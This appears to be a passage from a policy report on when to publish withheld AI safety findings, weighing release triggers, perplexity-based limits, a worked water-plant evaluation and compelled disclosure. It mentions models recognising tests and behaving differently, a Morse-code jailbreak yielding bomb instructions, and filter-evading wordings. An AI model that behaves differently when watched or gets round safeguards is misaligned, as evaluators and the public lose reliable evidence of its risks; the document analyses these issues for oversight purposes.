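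MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, already withholds some findings until a condition is met. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests how easily users can get AI systems to ignore their safeguards. It gives each system an overall grade but withholds its scores on particular hazards and kinds of attack until the test can report them with margins of error. Anyone will be able to see whether a later version includes those margins. However, this condition concerns the accuracy of the scores, and for at least one hazard MLCommons expects to keep publishing only results pooled across all the systems.

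Aspen Digital would apply similar timing to the models themselves. Trusted defenders would get early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and release would widen as the defenders became ready. The technical details would stay secret, but the rules, including who is eligible, would be public.

### Six candidate triggers

| Trigger | Who can observe it | How someone could game it | Likely misfire |
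|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has deployed and tested a safeguard | Outside testers with good access | Choose easy tests, or train the model on them | The safeguard passes the tests and fails against a new attack |
| A freely downloadable model has equal ability | Anyone with enough computing power | Test the downloadable model half-heartedly so that it looks weaker | The model has memorised the test questions |
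| Someone publishes the finding independently | Any informed reader | Insist that a small difference makes it another finding | The publication contains only part of the finding |
| The developer withdraws the model | Customers, but only for public access | Rename the model, or keep using it internally | Copies survive, or the method works on the successor |
| A serious incident occurs | Victims, investigators and regulators | Call the incident minor | Details reach imitators while the weakness is still open |
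| States verify an agreement | An inspectorate | Keep raising the standard of proof | A group outside the agreement uses the finding |

The most natural condition for releasing a finding is a tested safeguard, but AI models complicate the testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models are getting better at recognising artificial tests, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently. Tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Testers can also miss flaws. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release. A sensible condition would therefore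 require outside testers to keep attacking the safeguard for a fixed period after the developer deploys it.

A trigger based on equal ability in a downloadable model is easier to check, because nobody needs the holder's permission to run the test. It suits the verdict and the score, from which an attacker could by then learn little. But a secret method of drawing out the ability may become more dangerous once a strong model it works on is on thousands of private computers with no enforceable filter. The method should be released only when outside testers get the same result from a downloadable model *using only published methods*, because an attacker could then do as well without the secret one.

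Independent publication works better as a release trigger for AI findings than it did for bombs, because anybody with access to a model can try a published prompt in minutes. Partial publication remains a problem. A researcher might publish a prompt that succeeds 5 per cent of the time while the company's version succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the two should not count as the same finding.

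A model's withdrawal is a poor trigger for releasing findings, except for details that apply only to that model. If the developer ran the model only on its own computers, a weakness in its filter stops mattering when the last copy goes offline, but outsiders can't see when that happens.

If only a serious incident can trigger release, the findings come out after someone has already suffered harm. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an August 2026 opinion article in the Oman Observer, criticises the habit of waiting until an AI system causes serious harm to hold hearings and ask why nobody acted. An incident is more useful as a trigger for ending secrecy that should have ended earlier. It could require a company to publish the verdicts of its relevant past evaluations, while the attack methods stay secret until the weakness is fixed.

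A release trigger tied to a verified agreement between states would probably come too late. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government would accept, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects the same dispute over AI agreements, because opponents can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is inadequate. If release had to wait for "adequate" verification, the finding would be withheld until that dispute was settled.

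### How a measurable condition goes wrong

Replacing a word like "adequate" with a number does not settle the matter, as an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic showed in late 2026. On 22 November (the date given in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on AI development. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

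OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

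Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) described drawbacks to using this measure as a limit. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge amount of text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The next table uses figures from Kaplan's reply, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is an internal Anthropic index.

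| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Even if every developer had complied, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pretraining would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

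Developers could also cheat. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic warned that developers can shift the number by changing the training set-up or the evaluation format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text worse than its rivals and so stay within the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

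OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Pachocki acknowledged that developers use different data, that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity, and that nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity.

A release trigger that relied on perplexity would fail in the same way. If a company promised to publish a finding about GPT-4.5 once a downloadable model matched its perplexity, a downloadable model as capable as o3 could appear without setting off the trigger. The condition should instead be a score on the original evaluation, which outsiders would run while keeping some questions private. The holder of a finding could also combine several measurements, as Kaplan prefers for limits on development. Requiring all of them to meet their thresholds before releasing a dangerous method would reduce misfires,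 while meeting any one threshold could be enough to release a verdict.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a company wants to know whether an unreleased model would help beginners attack a water plant. It recruits 60 people with no hacking experience, gives half the model, and asks everyone to attack a practice copy of the plant's control system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a biological weapons test that likewise compares participants with and without access to a model.

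Twelve of the 30 people with the model took control of the pumps, compared with one of the 30 people without it. The gain of about 37 percentage points exceeded the company's danger threshold of 20. The model used two unknown flaws in the control software. The testers also found a wording that gets past the model's filter and an attack on old equipment that plants cannot patch.

The company tells the government and the software's supplier within three days. It then releases the rest as follows.

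| Part of the finding | When it becomes public | Adjudicator | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict, both scores, the number of people and the hours of expert effort | Within 14 days | None needed | None needed |
| The two software flaws | When the supplier releases a patch | The supplier | 90 days after the report |
| The wording that passed the filter | When outside testers have failed for 60 days to get past the repaired filter | An outside testing institute | 6 months |
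| The method of drawing out the ability | When outside testers get the same result from a downloadable model using only published methods | The institute | 24 months |
| The practice system and the questions | When testers stop using the test | The body that maintains the test | 24 months, then a fresh public justification |
| The transcripts | Auditors see them at once, and the public sees an edited version when the method comes out | The institute | 24 months |
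| The attack on equipment that plants cannot patch | No scheduled release | A review panel, every two years | None |

Charnock and colleagues recommend redacting sensitive information from transcripts when it is not central to the results, or restricting who may read the riskiest reports. The company in this example also publishes a cryptographic commitment to each withheld document on the day the test ends.

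The 24-month backstop on the method comes from the cost model, using the same invented numbers as before. If the trigger never misfires, the expected cost is 1 without a backstop and about 2 if the company must publish after 24 months even if the trigger hasn't fired. With a 12-month backstop it rises to about 8, because the method is still dangerous in some cases. But if the institute never notices that the trigger has fired, the expected cost with the 24-month backstop is about 19, which is worse than with the best fixed date. Somebody therefore has to pay the institute to test new downloadable models regularly.

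The institute could reduce misfires by requiring two teams to agree that the condition has been met. If each team would wrongly declare it met 15 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. The teams would probably share some tests and assumptions, so the true figure would be higher.

The attack with no scheduled release shows a limit of release triggers. The plants might replace their old equipment in 2035 or in 2060, and the company cannot know whether somebody in another country will still be using it. A trigger worded "when the last plant has replaced it" would almost never fire. The company might no longer exist by the time the last plant replaces its equipment, so the review panel needs its own copy of the finding.

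### When people need the finding before the trigger

If a finding stays secret until a safeguard exists, the safeguard may never be built, because secrecy reduces the pressure to build it, as it does with fixes for software flaws. A company that controls both the finding and the safeguard has another reason to delay, because the evidence against its product stays hidden until it acts.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, treats rigorous reporting as essential for public oversight. It argues that results help outsiders prepare for future dangers early enough to put safeguards in place and speed up defensive technology. On this view, publication is most useful in the early months, when a release trigger would keep the finding secret.

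The problem is worse for biological risks. War on the Rocks observed in July 2026 that governments and companies have no established arrangements for sharing information about biological risks from AI, whereas cybersecurity has had them for years. A company that finds a flaw in a browser knows whom to tell, but one that finds its model can help redesign a virus may have to decide for itself which laboratories, vaccine makers and officials count as defenders, and it will probably leave some out.

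Publishing the verdict early while withholding the method answers much of this objection. Suppose attackers who find the weakness on their own do 3 units of harm a month until the developer fixes it. Publishing the verdict would attract more attackers and add 1 unit a month, while publishing the method would add 9.

| What the public learns | Months until repair | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 36 |
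| The verdict | 6 | 24 |
| The verdict and the method | 6 | 72 |

With these invented figures, publishing the verdict is worthwhile if it shortens the repair to less than nine months. If the developer takes a year either way, publication raises the total harm to 48. The argument for early publication therefore depends on whether anyone can act on the verdict. It is strong if customers can switch to another model, and weaker if the only remedy is a vaccine that takes years to develop.

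A verdict published without its evidence may also fail to persuade. METR published its conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but it admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Readers may also suspect a company's own warnings, because a warning that makes a product sound powerful can look like advertising. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning its training delay made headlines, although index funds were also due to buy the shares that day.

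It would help to show the evidence privately to people who have reason to doubt it, such as a legislative committee, a competitor's safety staff or an academic critic with a security clearance. The public has a better reason to believe a verdict if a sceptic has read the transcripts and agrees with it. Daley recommends a version of this private review for treaty monitoring, in which a trusted panel protects the methods but publishes its conclusions and the range of uncertainty.

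The objection is still partly right. A democratic decision to ban a model or spend billions on defences might require a public debate about how the danger works, and that debate could reveal the method. A trigger written months earlier should not settle such a case, so a named official should be able to override it and release more than it allows, as well as less.

### Compelling disclosure when a model crosses a threshold

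A rule can also work in reverse, requiring the developer to disclose when a model crosses a danger threshold. IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* recommends that Congress require developers to report dangerous capability evaluation results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which would sort the reports and pass them on. The full version, published by the Federation of American Scientists under the same title, warns that threats may otherwise appear too suddenly for defenders to prepare. Stelling and colleagues, scoring one company's safety framework, similarly wanted it to promise to alert the authorities when a model reached a critical threshold, and to set redaction criteria in advance.

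Some developers' safety frameworks already specify dangerous abilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about developing or deploying a model, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A law could require reporting at the same thresholds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes stronger legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the legislation would include mandatory safety thresholds, evaluators working inside companies, and government power to block models that fail independent tests.

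A duty to report gives developers a reason to test badly. Open Philanthropy points out that commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that" rely on accurate evaluations. A company that would rather not report could run a short test with little effort, or skip it.

The law could reverse that incentive by requiring a report whenever a test cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above a threshold such as 20 per cent. A model that succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts could have a true rate as high as 34 per cent, so the company would have to report it. A model that succeeds in 30 of 200 attempts has the same score of 15 per cent, but the larger test just rules out a rate above 20 per cent. A company that wants to avoid reporting would have to test more. It could still use weak methods to draw out the ability, so the law would also have to set a minimum effort or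 let outsiders repeat the test.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that if the law defines dangerous abilities vaguely, companies afraid of liability may submit so many reports that nobody can find the important ones. Others may stay silent because they are unsure whether the law protects them.

Compelled disclosure and release triggers work well together because they apply to different parts of a finding. When a model crosses the threshold, the law should require disclosure of the verdict, first to the government and defenders and then to the public within a few weeks. The method should stay secret until its own trigger is met. If the law requires only a report to the government, officials may become another holder of the finding with no duty to publish it.

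### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Governments held most nuclear secrets, but companies hold most findings about AI models, and their reasons for secrecy are often commercial. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. A trigger based on danger would not release such information, because a trade secret can stay valuable long after the related danger has passed. Outsiders therefore need to know the reason for each redaction. A company can also go bankrupt or be sold, and its obligations to publish may then disappear unless someone else holds the documents.

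AI also moves faster than nuclear technology did. American officials measured nuclear secrecy in decades, and scientists spent about twenty years preparing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI developers would trail by 13 to 14 months, instead of six or seven, if they could not learn from American models and research. A panel that needs a year's notice to consider an exemption would often rule on a model that others had already matched. The estimate also supports caution about publishing methods, since releasing one could shorten a rival's delay by months.

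The most important difference may be that AI models can be copied. In 1946 a government could disclose the theory of a bomb and keep the factories, and a rival still had years of work ahead. Someone who has stolen or downloaded a model already has the equivalent of the factory. If that person lacks only a secret prompt to unlock a dangerous ability, publishing the prompt gives them the ability in an afternoon. Daley similarly concludes that a monitoring system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden model only after someone has trained and copied it.

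Staged release under international control also assumed that rivals would accept some balance. Daley points out that this basis for restraint may not exist if a lead in AI can produce a lasting monopoly, because the leading country would have little reason to give up its advantage.

The comparison still holds in part. Inspectors can look for large computing centres much as they once looked for uranium plants, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But a model can also gain abilities without another training run, by reasoning for longer when people use it. Inspectors who watched only the training could miss when an old, published method became dangerous again.
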